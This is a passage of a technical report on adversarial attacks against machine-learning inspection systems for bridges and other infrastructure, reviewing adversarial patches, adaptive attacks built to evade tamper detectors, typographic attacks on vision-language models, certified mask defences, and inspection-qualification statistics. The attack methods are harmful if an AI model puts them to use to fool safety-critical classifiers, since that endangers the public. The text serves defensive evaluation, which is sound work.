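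Natural wear is far less harmful on average than wear chosen by a program. A classifier with ordinary training still classified 90.1% of photographs of real damaged signs correctly. The contrast resembles the one between random noise and a computed change. However, Irshad and colleagues compared their chosen wear with unaltered signs, not with wear the generator had drawn at random, so it is uncertain how much the search contributed. Adding the computed wear to the training pictures raised accuracy on the real damaged signs to 95.4%, more than halving the errors. Adding ordinary image faults raised it to 93.4%.

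Even if natural weathering hid a crack from the model in only one cracked photograph in 1,000, an owner with 50,000 photographs of cracks should expect about 50 misses from this cause. The problem may also be harder in inspection than on roads, because a model should ignore wear on a sign, but wear on a bridge may be the defect itself or may cover one. Irshad and colleagues' method assumes an object made of a single material, and they tested it only on signs, so they give no error rate for weathered steel or concrete.

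### How much human inspectors miss

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies on seven bridges and published the results in 2001 as *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*. In routine inspections, an inspector rates the condition of each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9 in whole numbers. Together, the inspectors gave each part four or five different ratings on average. They disagreed so much that at least 48% of the individual ratings had to be wrong, whichever value was correct, and 58% differed from FHWA's own reference ratings.

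In closer inspections, the inspectors usually found large, obvious problems but missed small ones. On one bridge, all 42 inspectors reported the failing paint and 41 reported general corrosion, but only three noticed a crack that FHWA had planted in a small weld, and two noticed a missing rivet head. On another bridge, 42 to 44 inspectors had the chance to find each of seven weld cracks. They found a crack in 12 of 304 chances, or 3.9%.

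The inspectors who found weld cracks tended to get closer to the welds, look from more angles and take longer. They also inspected fewer bridges per year. These are only correlations, but they suggest that many misses came from not looking closely at the right place. A drone that flies a fixed route at a fixed distance could reduce such misses, as long as the route covers the welds.

### The fracture at Memphis

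On 11 May 2021, contractors examining the hanger cables of the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis noticed that a steel girder had partly fractured. The girder ties the ends of an arch together, and the fracture had gone right through one of its side plates. The authorities closed the six-lane bridge that day. It reopened on 2 August after a $10 million repair, according to Tudor (2022, *National Roadshow Series*).

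The crack had been visible for years. In *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021) identify it in drone video from May 2019 and find what appears to be the same crack in a kayaker's photograph from 2016. It grew between 2019 and 2021.

The fracture began as two cracks inside the plate, 6¾ and 8 inches long, which nobody could see from outside until the remaining steel gave way. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that forensic engineers concluded the weld had probably cracked within hours of being completed in the factory, then stayed unchanged for years. If the engineers are right, both cracks were already there when the bridge opened in about 1973 and when inspectors tested welds on it with ultrasound in 1982. The inspection record for this weld notes only a one-inch flaw in a different spot, which the inspectors judged acceptable.

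In a statement of 17 May, the Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT, 2021) blamed a single employee, who had carried out the inspections in both 2019 and 2020, and dismissed him. The drone video that showed the crack came from a separate inspection of the cables and the upper part of the bridge. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) reports that the department later acknowledged that a different inspector had examined the girder in 2018 and also missed the crack.

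The department's internal report called for new management and a reorganisation of the inspection programme that had missed the crack, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* reports that FHWA reviewed the programme at the state's request and made 18 recommendations in November 2021.

### Whether beating people is enough

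Supporters of learned inspection can argue from this record that a model only has to be better than the people it assists or replaces. Kompanets and colleagues tested this for fatigue cracks in steel bridges. They used a probability of detection curve, which gives the chance that an inspection method finds a crack of a given length. The table gives values calculated from their curve and from two existing curves for human inspectors. One of the human curves comes from a recommended practice by DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, and rests partly on expert opinion. The other comes from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues.

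| Crack length | AI detector | Inspectors, DNV GL | Inspectors, Campbell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 66% | 36% | 47% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | 99.5% |

The detector does better than both human curves for cracks up to about 150 millimetres. For longer cracks it does worse than Campbell's inspectors, but the last two figures in their column are extrapolations, because their experiment had no cracks longer than about 137 millimetres.

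The comparison favours the detector, which was not tested on the same cracks as the inspectors behind the two curves. Its 239 test pictures came from routine inspections, and each shows a crack that an inspector had already found, measured and marked on the steel. The detector missed 10% of these cracks. The test could not include cracks that inspectors had overlooked, and those may be harder for a model to find as well. The marks could also have helped the detector, because it may have learned from its training pictures that writing on the steel often accompanies a crack.

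Kompanets and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.01 to keep its misses to 10%, and it then raised false alarms in 20% of the pictures. If the rate were the same on ordinary inspection photographs, an owner with 10,000 of them would have to check about 2,000 with false alarms.

Earlier comparisons of models and human inspectors conflict. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study in which a model outperformed an inspector on concrete bridge piers, and another in which a model with about 90% accuracy classified most surface irregularities as cracks. In a third, an inspector found 90% of cracks with a model's help and 60% without it. The third result supports using both, and Kompanets and colleagues recommend their detector as an addition to visual inspection.

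Even a model that is better on average can be a worse choice for a whole network of bridges. If every bridge owner uses the same model, a kind of crack that it can't recognise will go unreported everywhere, year after year. Inspectors differ, so the next one may notice what the last one missed. In the FHWA test, each of the seven weld cracks was found by at least one inspector.

The Memphis case weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. One inspector missed the fracture twice, and a change of inspector in 2018 hadn't helped. Inspectors share training, habits and blind spots. FHWA's inspectors found the weld cracks so rarely that a second visit would probably have failed too. Differences between inspectors help most when each has a fair chance of finding the defect, which FHWA's inspectors didn't have with small weld cracks.

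The supplier of a shared model can correct an error in every copy at once, while an agency has to retrain inspectors one by one. But somebody has to discover the error first. At Memphis, people who had come to look at the cables found the fracture by chance. If drones and models replace most visits to a bridge, fewer people will be there to notice such things.

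## Tests of defences

Inspection relies more on the model being hard to fool when people visit a structure less often. An owner can train the model on attacks, cover parts of each picture before classifying it, add a check for tampering, or take a second kind of measurement. Researchers have tested all of these defences, but mostly with altered image files and rarely with altered objects.

### Training on attacks

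Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training adds an attacker to the process:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε

Here L is the error on picture x with correct label y, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the error most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Suppose one network has an error of 0.1 on a plain picture and 2.0 after the worst allowed change, while another has 0.3 and 0.6. Adversarial training favours the second network because its worst-case error is lower, even though ordinary training would favour the first.

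Nobody can search every allowed change, so the training program runs a quick attack, often of 10 or 20 steps, and trains the network on the changes it finds. If those attacks are weak, the network may still fail against stronger ones.

This concern applies to the results for power-line insulators. *Adversarially Robust and Explainable Insulator Defect Detection for Smart Grid Infrastructure* (2026) describes a detector that looks for missing caps in a public set of 848 photographs. The white-box attacks could change each pixel value by up to 48 brightness steps out of 255. Without adversarial training, the detector's mAP fell from 98.9 to 88.9 under a one-step attack and to 90.8 under a 20-step attack. With adversarial training, the scores were 93.2 and 94.5 respectively, and the score on unaltered pictures stayed at 98.9.

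The 20-step attack did less damage than the one-step attack, when it should have done more. The published settings suggest why. Each step moved a pixel by a twentieth of the limit from a random starting point, so a pixel whose random start moved it in the wrong direction could never reach the limit. Even if every step pushed the same way, the average change would be only about three quarters as large as the one-step attack's. The undefended detector lost surprisingly little accuracy. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network, on a different task, was almost always wrong after changes of just eight steps. A better attack would probably lower all these scores, including the defended ones. The test set had only 85 pictures, 25 with defects, so a small loss of ordinary accuracy would be hard to notice.

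Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training-based robust model for transmission line’s insulator defect classification against cyber-attacks*, report the same odd result. Their detector's mAP fell by up to 14% under the one-step attack but only 9.9% under the many-step one. They also propose adversarial training as the remedy.

The tests on vibration data used a wider range of attacks. In *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) pulled a model car across a 1:20 scale bridge fitted with 18 acceleration sensors. A network used the readings to tell an undamaged bridge from three degrees of cracking. They also tested the three-storey structure that Champneys and colleagues had used in their attacks. Their version of adversarial training adds a term that keeps the network's internal representations of different conditions far apart. The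 figures are percentages of correct answers, and all the attacks were white-box.

| Change to the sensor data | Bridge, ordinary training | Bridge, adversarial training | Three-storey structure, ordinary training | Three-storey structure, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 95.9 |
| One-step attack | 38.1 | 87.0 | 13.8 | 77.2 |
| Many-step attack | 26.8 | 81.1 | 6.5 | 76.5 |
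| Carlini–Wagner attack, 1,000 steps | 1.2 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 55.5 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against the first two attacks. But the defended bridge network got only 25.2% right against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, even though the training had included examples of this attack. Guessing would score about the same if the four conditions were equally common. Accuracy against the many-step attack fell from 81% to 57% when the limit on the size of its changes rose from 0.003 to 0.005. An outsider would have a harder time, since the defended bridge network was right at least 93% of the time when the attacks came from a surrogate model.

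On the bridge, the defence raised the error rate on data without attacks from 0.5% to 3%, a sixfold increase. The ordinary networks' scores are probably too high, because they cover the whole dataset, including the 70% used to train them.

Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection*, tested attacks and defences on classifiers using pictures of baby-soother parts from a Philips factory. The classifiers were between 93% and 98% accurate, but their accuracy fell below 30% under three of four attacks. Of five defences, only adversarial training remained effective across the attacks.

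The attacks on insulators, vibration readings and soother parts all altered data after capture. Rožanec and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tampers with the inspection camera. The results are useful to an owner who fears a break-in to the camera or network, but they provide little evidence of how the defences would handle a patch on the part itself. The defended networks were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole input, and in the baggage experiment that kind of training barely helped against printed objects.

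### A printed patch on a car roof

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a real object. They wanted to detect cars from above despite a printed patch on the roof. They had only 780 training pictures, and many inspection companies have about as few. They tried adversarial training, found it unstable and dropped it.

During training, their own method puts patches of random noise on the cars instead of computing attacks. It also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves. The blackout caused many false alarms at first, because the detector learned to report anything that wasn't black. A last round of training that included whole pictures fixed this. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present.

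| Patch on the roof | Undefended | Ordinary retraining on local pictures | Wang, Lau and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Designed for the undefended detector, on image files | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Designed for the undefended detector, printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Designed with knowledge of the defence, on image files | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

This is the best physical result for any of the training methods here, and the printed patch was almost exactly as harmful as the digital one. But the researchers printed only the patch for the undefended detector. Nobody has shown how the defended detector performs against a printed patch designed to beat it. In digital tests, the strongest such patch lowered the defended detector's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.50.

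Average confidence also doesn't show how many cars the detector missed. With the printed patch, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 around the average of 0.75. If they followed a bell curve, about one car in seven would score below 0.50. The defence was also more sensitive to motion blur. On fast-moving toy cars with no patch, its confidence fell to 0.65, while the detector with ordinary retraining scored 0.95.

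The method would need careful adapting for cracks. A diagonal crack fills little of the box drawn around it, unlike a car, and the rest of the box is concrete. Blacking out everything outside the box would therefore remove much less of what might mislead the model.

### Masks and proofs

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can change the classifier's answer. The best-known one against patches is *PatchCleanser* (2021), which works with any classifier and covers parts of the picture with blank squares called masks.

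For example, a defender might have four masks of 4 by 4 pixels, one for each corner of a 6-by-6 picture, to cover a patch of 2 by 2. The patch can occupy columns 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 or 5–6. The left-hand masks cover the first three of these positions and the right-hand masks cover the last three. The top and bottom masks cover the rows in the same way, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it lies.

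The defender then classifies the picture as follows:

1. Classify four copies, each with a different mask. If all four answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer is in the minority and add every other mask to it in turn. If its answer never changes, return that answer.
3. If no minority answer survives, return the majority's answer.

A clean picture is certified if the classifier gets it right under every single mask and every pair of masks, ten combinations in this example. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, and mask A covers it. The copy with mask A is identical to the clean picture with mask A, so the classifier gets it right, and still does when the defender adds a second mask. Step 2 rejects any copy with a wrong answer, because one of the added masks is A, which covers the patch and restores the right answer. The defence therefore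 gives the right answer whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and can certify. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, and gets 83.9% of unattacked pictures right.

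*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size with a single round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch position exactly k times. If the answers disagree, the method returns the answer that appears exactly k times, or the majority answer if there is none. A patch seems able to defeat this rule. Suppose there are ten masks and k is 2, so the patch is hidden in two masked copies of the image and visible in eight. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer on seven of those eight and the right answer on the other, there are three right answers and seven wrong ones. No answer appears exactly twice, so the method returns the wrong one. Until someone fixes this, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

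The result depends heavily on what the pictures show. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with 36 masks, which make 666 combinations, and a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures. One mask can hide the number on a speed limit sign, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training on masked pictures raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%, because the classifier learned to use whatever remained visible.

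That remedy is limited for cracks because the masks can hide them. In the larger of the two versions, each mask was 30% as wide as the picture, so two side by side could hide a crack more than half as wide as the tile. "No crack" would then be the right answer for the masked picture. Sound concrete still looks sound under any mask and should be easy to certify, so the proof would protect mainly against false alarms. On a dataset like the bridge-deck photographs, where 85% of the tiles show no crack, a model could reach a certified accuracy of 85% without certifying any cracked tiles.

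A weaker guarantee might suit inspection better. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing defence that merely raises a warning if any single mask changes the model's answer. If a patch makes the model miss a crack, masking the patch lets the model detect the crack again, and the tile goes to an inspector. The crack must remain recognisable under any one mask, but need not remain so under two. The defence still fails for defects small enough for one mask to hide, and each sound tile has 36 extra chances to cause a false warning.

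Zhou and colleagues also point out that the usual certificate applies to clean pictures, but an owner can't know whether a picture from the field is clean. When a patch fools the classifier, the classifier gives one answer for the unmasked picture and another when a mask covers the patch, so the patched picture fails the test. Their new method can certify some patched pictures by using up to four masks at once. It certifies 35.1% of pictures on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels wide.

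All these proofs hold only for a single patch no larger than a stated size. They don't cover a painted car, patterned clothing, a change of lighting, or several small objects spread through a bag. The size limit is severe for close-up inspection. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels across. If the bridge drone's tiles were 224 pixels wide, that patch would measure only 3 to 6 millimetres on the concrete, and the proof would not cover a larger sticker.

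### Looking for signs of tampering

Another approach is to put a filter or detector in front of an unchanged classifier. Some programs smooth or compress the picture to try to destroy the pattern. Others look for areas with unusual detail, then blank them out or send the picture to a person.

In the soother test, three simple filters restored accuracy to 98% under an attack called DeepFool. DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so a slight blur is often enough to change it back. The same filters failed against two standard attacks that alter the image by the full amount allowed.

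An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. If a detector gives each picture a suspicion score s, the attacker subtracts it from the quantity to maximise:

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − μ·s(t(x′)) ]

The program now searches for a pattern that fools the classifier without triggering the detector, and μ sets the balance between these two goals. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding or compression, that blocks this search. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while designing the pattern, then test the result on the real defence. In 2017 work cited by Wang, Lau and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

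A defence can also seem strong because it disrupts the usual attack programs without removing the weakness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's graded answers instead of plain labels. In its original test, attack success fell from 95% to below 0.5%. The method had shrunk the gradients, which attackers use to work out how each input affects the score, by a factor of 10³⁰. Yang and colleagues tried distillation on the bridge data, where accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 1.0%, no better than the undefended network's 1.2%. On the three-storey structure, accuracy was 38.9% with distillation and zero without it.

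The car-roof experiment included PAD, a recent patch finder that compares how much information different areas contain and how well they compress. In one published example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had blanked out. The attackers had not designed the patch to evade PAD, but they had made it smooth to survive printing, which also removed some of the fine detail that patch finders use. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) still lists adaptive attackers and physical conditions among the open problems for patch defences.

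Detectors are also harder to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary pictures. If one picture in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer gets about 100 false flags for each attack caught and may stop taking the flags seriously. This is less of a problem where people already review many pictures, and a large printed pattern on a girder should be obvious to anyone who looks.

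### More views and other sensors

Adding a second kind of measurement restricts the attacker, because the same physical change must work against both. Paint that hides a crack from a camera does not affect an ultrasonic pulse inside the steel. Adding more photographs taken the same way helps much less, because their errors tend to coincide.

How the system combines the measurements matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5, and an attacker lowers the camera's crack score to 0.1 while the ultrasonic score stays at 0.7. A system that raises the alarm if either score is above 0.5 still catches the crack. One that averages the scores gets 0.4 and misses it, even though the attacker fooled only one sensor. The first system is safer but produces more false alarms, because each sensor adds its own.

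An attacker may also find a property that affects both a camera and a lidar sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so ink affects it less than it affects a camera, but an object's shape affects both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues designed the shapes of 3D-printed objects to mislead both sensors at once. Li, Zheng and colleagues surveyed over 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) and named the fragility of systems that combine sensors as an overlooked problem.

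Stereo vision shows how two measurements can share a weakness. Two cameras a short distance apart photograph the same object, and software finds how far each point shifts between the pictures:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres between the two cameras, a shift of 12 pixels between their images means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and measure a shift of 16 or 8 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

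*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then seemed close enough to make an autonomous car brake. The same error occurred with several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and an ordinary fence can cause it without an attacker. The team built defences that recognise repeated patterns or change how the models respond to them, and tested these in simulation and on a real vehicle.

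Other attacks on stereo vision suggest that a second camera makes the attacker's task harder, though far from impossible. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a computed texture had little effect unless the designers made it consistent between the two cameras' views. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that printed patches worked poorly when they only repeated a computed texture, but that patches with regular gaps added misled a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense.

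For inspection, a sensor that relies on different physics should therefore help more than a second camera. It could also find defects that no camera can see, which would be useful even if there were no attacks. Such a sensor can still miss defects, as the ultrasonic tests at Memphis in 1982 apparently missed the cracks.

### Models that combine pictures and language

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, might be harder to fool because they have learned from far more varied pictures. They could also describe an odd sticker instead of just giving a score. There is a little indirect evidence that they resist attacks designed for other models. Lou and colleagues' painted car pattern did much less harm to GLIP, a detector trained on pictures and text, than to YOLOv3 or YOLOX. But GLIP is older than the assistants of 2025 and 2026, and the pattern wasn't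 designed for it.

An attack designed for such a model could do much more. Many vision-language models use the same few image encoders to turn pictures into numbers, and anyone can download some of these encoders. An attacker could therefore have white-box access to part of a system whose other parts are secret. Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that a weakness in a shared encoder spreads to every system built on it. They list a 2025 attack, digital rather than physical, on the encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

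Written words in an image can also mislead vision-language models, a weakness that most older classifiers lack. In 2021 OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Inspectors often write on steel and concrete, so an owner would need to test how a vision-language model responds to such marks. The evidence on printed patches is too limited to show whether the newest models resist them better than ordinary detectors, so an owner shouldn't assume that they do.

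### How to test a defence

The car-roof experiment is a good model for the first part of a test. It compared the defended detector with an undefended one on clean pictures, random patches, patches made for another model and patches made with knowledge of the defence. The random patches matter because the defence may only have trained the detector to ignore unfamiliar stickers.

The adaptive attack needs the most effort, and its designers should keep trying after the first failure. Wang, Lau and colleagues changed their attack in five ways, one at a time, and the defended detector's confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 across these versions. The most damaging version started from a random pattern, although the patch made for the undefended detector had seemed a better starting point. Testers should report the lowest score. Ideally, the attackers would gain nothing if the defence succeeded.

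Simple checks can reveal a broken attack. Allowing a larger change should do at least as much damage as allowing a smaller one, and a properly tuned many-step attack should do at least as much as a single-step attack. An attack with no limit on the change should nearly always succeed. The insulator results fail the check on the number of steps, and testing should have stopped until the attack was repaired.

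The next stage is to make the objects, including some with patterns designed against the defended system, and test them with the real camera or scanner. For a crack detector, this means running the missing experiment on cracked specimens with the defence in place. The results should show how many defects of each kind the whole system missed, because an average can hide poor performance on one kind, as it did in the baggage experiment.

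The same system should then inspect ordinary objects in rain, poor light and motion blur, to measure how often the defence raises false alarms when there is no attack. The alarm threshold has to stay the same in both tests. Otherwise, a supplier could lower it for the attack test and raise it for the false-alarm test, and so pass both with a detector that would fail one of them at any single setting.

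## What qualification tests can show, and what regulators require

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do not rely on an inspection method until somebody has shown that it finds defects, a step they call qualification. The statistics used in qualification date from the days of ultrasonic probes and X-ray film, but they also work for a neural network as long as nobody is trying to fool it.

### Finding 29 out of 29

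Qualification is usually based on the probability of detecting defects of a given kind and size. A handbook on the website of the crack-growth prediction program AFGROW describes two ways to estimate this probability. The US Air Force prefers to test cracks of many sizes and fit a curve, as Kompanets and colleagues did for their bridge detector. NASA qualifies its vendors with cracks of a single size and counts how many they find.

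In the best-known version of the single-size test, an inspector has to find all of 29 cracks. If the inspector finds 90% of such cracks in the long run, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of passing is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Anyone who finds 90% of cracks or fewer will therefore pass less than 5% of the time. *Data Points*, an explainer from the standards organisation ASTM, expresses this as at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, and describes the test as one way to qualify aerospace inspectors. With 28 cracks, someone who finds 90% would pass 5.2% of the time, which is just too high, so the current NASA standard requires 29 flawed specimens for this method. NASA also publishes guidance on what smaller samples can show.

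Even a good inspector who finds 95% of cracks in the long run passes the test only 23% of the time. An inspector who passes on the first attempt therefore probably finds well over 90% of cracks.

That reasoning fails if the candidate can keep retaking the test, which is much easier for software than for people. A supplier can run 20 versions of a model on the same 29 scans in an afternoon. If each version finds 90% of cracks and their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them finds all 29. The tester therefore has to keep the specimens away from the supplier and count every attempt.

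Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that the 90% detection shown by a pass reduces the number of such cracks in service by only a factor of ten. US rules for commercial aircraft require the chance of catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour, so most of that safety must come from other sources, such as the aircraft's design and repeated inspections. Showing 99% detection with the same 95% confidence requires detecting 299 cracks without a miss, and showing 99.9% requires 2,995.

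False alarms need a separate test, because a model that reports a crack in every picture would also find 29 cracks out of 29. Koshti (2019), at NASA, uses the same kind of statistics to set an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If a model raises no alarm on 29 sound specimens, its false alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, far too high for a drone that takes thousands of photographs.

### Test defects and future defects

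The calculation treats the 29 cracks as a random sample of the cracks inspectors will later look for with the method. But the test cracks come from a workshop, and they can differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices for decades. Prosser (2023) describes NASA's reanalysis of detection data from the 1970s. The original team had used the same set of flaws for every inspection method, so the range of sizes was wrong for some methods. They had also etched the cracks with chemicals, which only one method needed, and this may have made the results for others, such as X-rays, too optimistic. The study included no specimens without flaws, so nobody could estimate the rate of false alarms.

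The choice of specimens matters even more when testing a model than when testing a person. A person may find a crack one day and miss it the next, so repeated attempts on one specimen add some information. A model with fixed weights produces the same output for the same image file every time, and even 29 separate photographs of one crack, taken minutes apart, are much closer to one trial than to 29.

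Each new version of a neural network needs its own test, because the general record of its method may not apply to it. NASA sets its standard flaw sizes cautiously, so that most inspectors with the right training and certificate should be able to find them, as Suits, Walker and Prosser explain in a guide to such studies. This works because people with the same training perform roughly alike, whereas two neural networks with the same design may perform differently if they were trained on different pictures.

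Even a perfectly representative sample tells the owner about an average. If p(x) is the chance that the model finds a defect with appearance x, the test estimates

average of p(x) over ordinary defects

while an opponent who can alter the object is interested in

lowest p(x) over everything the opponent can make

A model can detect 99% of ordinary cracks and still miss every crack that someone deliberately hides. Suppose one cracked surface in 10,000 has a rust pattern that always hides the crack from the model. A test with 29 random specimens has a 0.3% chance of including such a surface, and the tester would need about 30,000 specimens for a 95% chance. The pattern hardly matters in ordinary use, because it causes only one miss in 10,000. But someone who discovers it can paint it over any crack they want to hide. A computed patch practically never occurs by accident, so testing more ordinary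 specimens would not reveal its effect.

The same arithmetic applies if the tester puts attack patterns on the specimens. Finding 29 out of 29 cracks beside 29 separately designed patterns would support at least 90% detection against patterns of that kind, made by a team with that skill, time and knowledge of the model. Using 29 prints of one design would mostly test that design. A better team next year would produce patterns from a different population, so the result can't establish that team's chances of success. The main difference from metal fatigue is that attackers can study the inspection method and adapt to it.

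### Two inspectors who miss the same things

Owners often try to make up for an imperfect inspector by adding another. If each misses 10% of defects and their errors are independent, both miss the same defect 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the same things mislead them both, the figure can be as high as 10%, and the second inspector adds nothing. For two inspectors with the same miss rate q, the general formula is

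both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With q = 10%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

Inspectors do not have to copy each other for this to happen. Suppose 80% of defects are easy, and each inspector misses 2% of them, while the remaining 20% are hard and each misses 42%. Each inspector still misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, they both miss

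0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² ≈ 3.6%

of all defects. Nearly all of these are hard ones, such as cracks under dirt or in awkward corners. The joint rate can also fall below 1%, if one inspector is good at exactly the defects that the other finds difficult, as a different kind of sensor may be.

Two models trained on the same pictures share many causes of error. Both learned from the same wrong labels, and neither was trained on the kinds of crack that nobody photographed. If both started from the same public network, they probably share some of its weaknesses too. An owner can measure the overlap by running both models on the same defects. If each misses 20 out of 200 and their errors are independent, both will miss about 2 of the same defects. If both miss the same 12 instead, the second model catches only 8 of the 20 defects that the first one missed, and the pair misses 6% of the defects instead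 of 1%.

Testing each model separately doesn't show how often both miss the same defect. Two models can each find 29 out of 29 defects in a test and still both miss every defect outside it. To claim with 95% confidence that both models miss the same defect no more than 1% of the time, a tester needs to run them on 299 defects and find none that both miss.

An attack increases the overlap between two models' misses, because the attacker looks for patterns that fool models in general. Suppose a pattern hides a crack from the first model 60% of the time, and two thirds of those successes transfer to the second. Both models then miss the crack 40% of the time. An owner who multiplied the 60% by the second model's ordinary miss rate of 10% would have expected 6%. The transfer rate is invented, but Goodfellow and colleagues fooled twelve networks together about as easily as one, and the baggage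 detectors in *X-Adv* shared much of their weakness. Measuring joint misses on ordinary defects therefore gives a lower limit on the overlap, and the owner would have to measure joint misses again on attacked defects.

### Where the model stands in the inspection

The same model can be fairly harmless in one role and dangerous in another. It can be the only inspector, as on a casting line where nobody checks the parts that pass. It can decide which pictures people look at, or act as a second reader that checks everything after a person has. It can also set the order in which people visit structures, when they will visit every one anyway.

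The following example is invented. A person working alone misses 20 of 100 defects. The model misses 10 in ordinary use and 60 under attack. A person who reviews the model's alarms wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real defects it flags. The table assumes that the person's errors and the model's are independent.

| Use of the model | Defects missed, no attack | Defects missed, attack |
|---|---|---|
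| None, a person inspects everything | 20 | 20 |
| Sole inspector | 10 | 60 |
| Filter, a person reviews the alarms | 19 | 64 |
| Second reader after a person | 2 | 12 |
| Sets the order of physical checks | 20 | 20, some of them found late |

A reviewer who sees only the model's alarms can reject them but can't catch defects the model missed. Adding the reviewer therefore reduces false alarms but can only increase misses, since some rejected alarms may be real defects. Owners may want that trade because false alarms cost money, but saying that "a person checks the results" wrongly suggests that the review protects against misses.

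A filter therefore carries more hidden risk than any other arrangement except sole use. When the model is the sole inspector, nobody looks at the pictures, so a strange pattern or a gradual decline in quality can go unnoticed indefinitely, though the owner at least knows that everything depends on the model. Reviewers behind a filter see some of the pictures and might notice that alarms have become rare or that a flagged tile has half a sticker in it, but they get no information about what the filter discards. If the company retrains the model on the reviewers' decisions, the new version learns from the alarms but not from the misses.

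An owner can detect these misses by having people inspect a random sample of the discarded pictures. If they look at 299 and find no defect, fewer than 1% of the discarded pictures contain one, with 95% confidence. Among 10,000 discarded pictures, almost 100 could still show cracks. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a model that performs badly in general, but it is unlikely to catch a single attack, because inspecting 3% of the discarded pictures gives only a 3% chance of seeing the one affected.

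The second reader does best in the table because an attack on it can't undo what the person has already found. In the worst case, the owner is back to 20 misses, provided the person works as carefully as before. If people relax because the model will check their work, and their own miss rate rises from 20% to 35%, the pair misses 21 defects under attack, slightly more than the person used to miss alone. Recording the person's decision before showing the model's answer removes one reason to relax, but not all of them.

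If a model only sets the order of inspections, an attack can only delay them, provided the crew eventually visits every bridge. If a full round takes two years and an attacker sends a bridge to the end of the queue, a crack in it has up to two years to grow. Whether that delay matters depends on the crack. If the budget runs out after the top 60% of the list, the ranking determines which bridges go uninspected, even though nobody decided to use the model as a filter.

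### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring protection against altered objects. Article 15 sets requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its fourth paragraph, on general robustness, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. This would cover wet concrete and new cameras.

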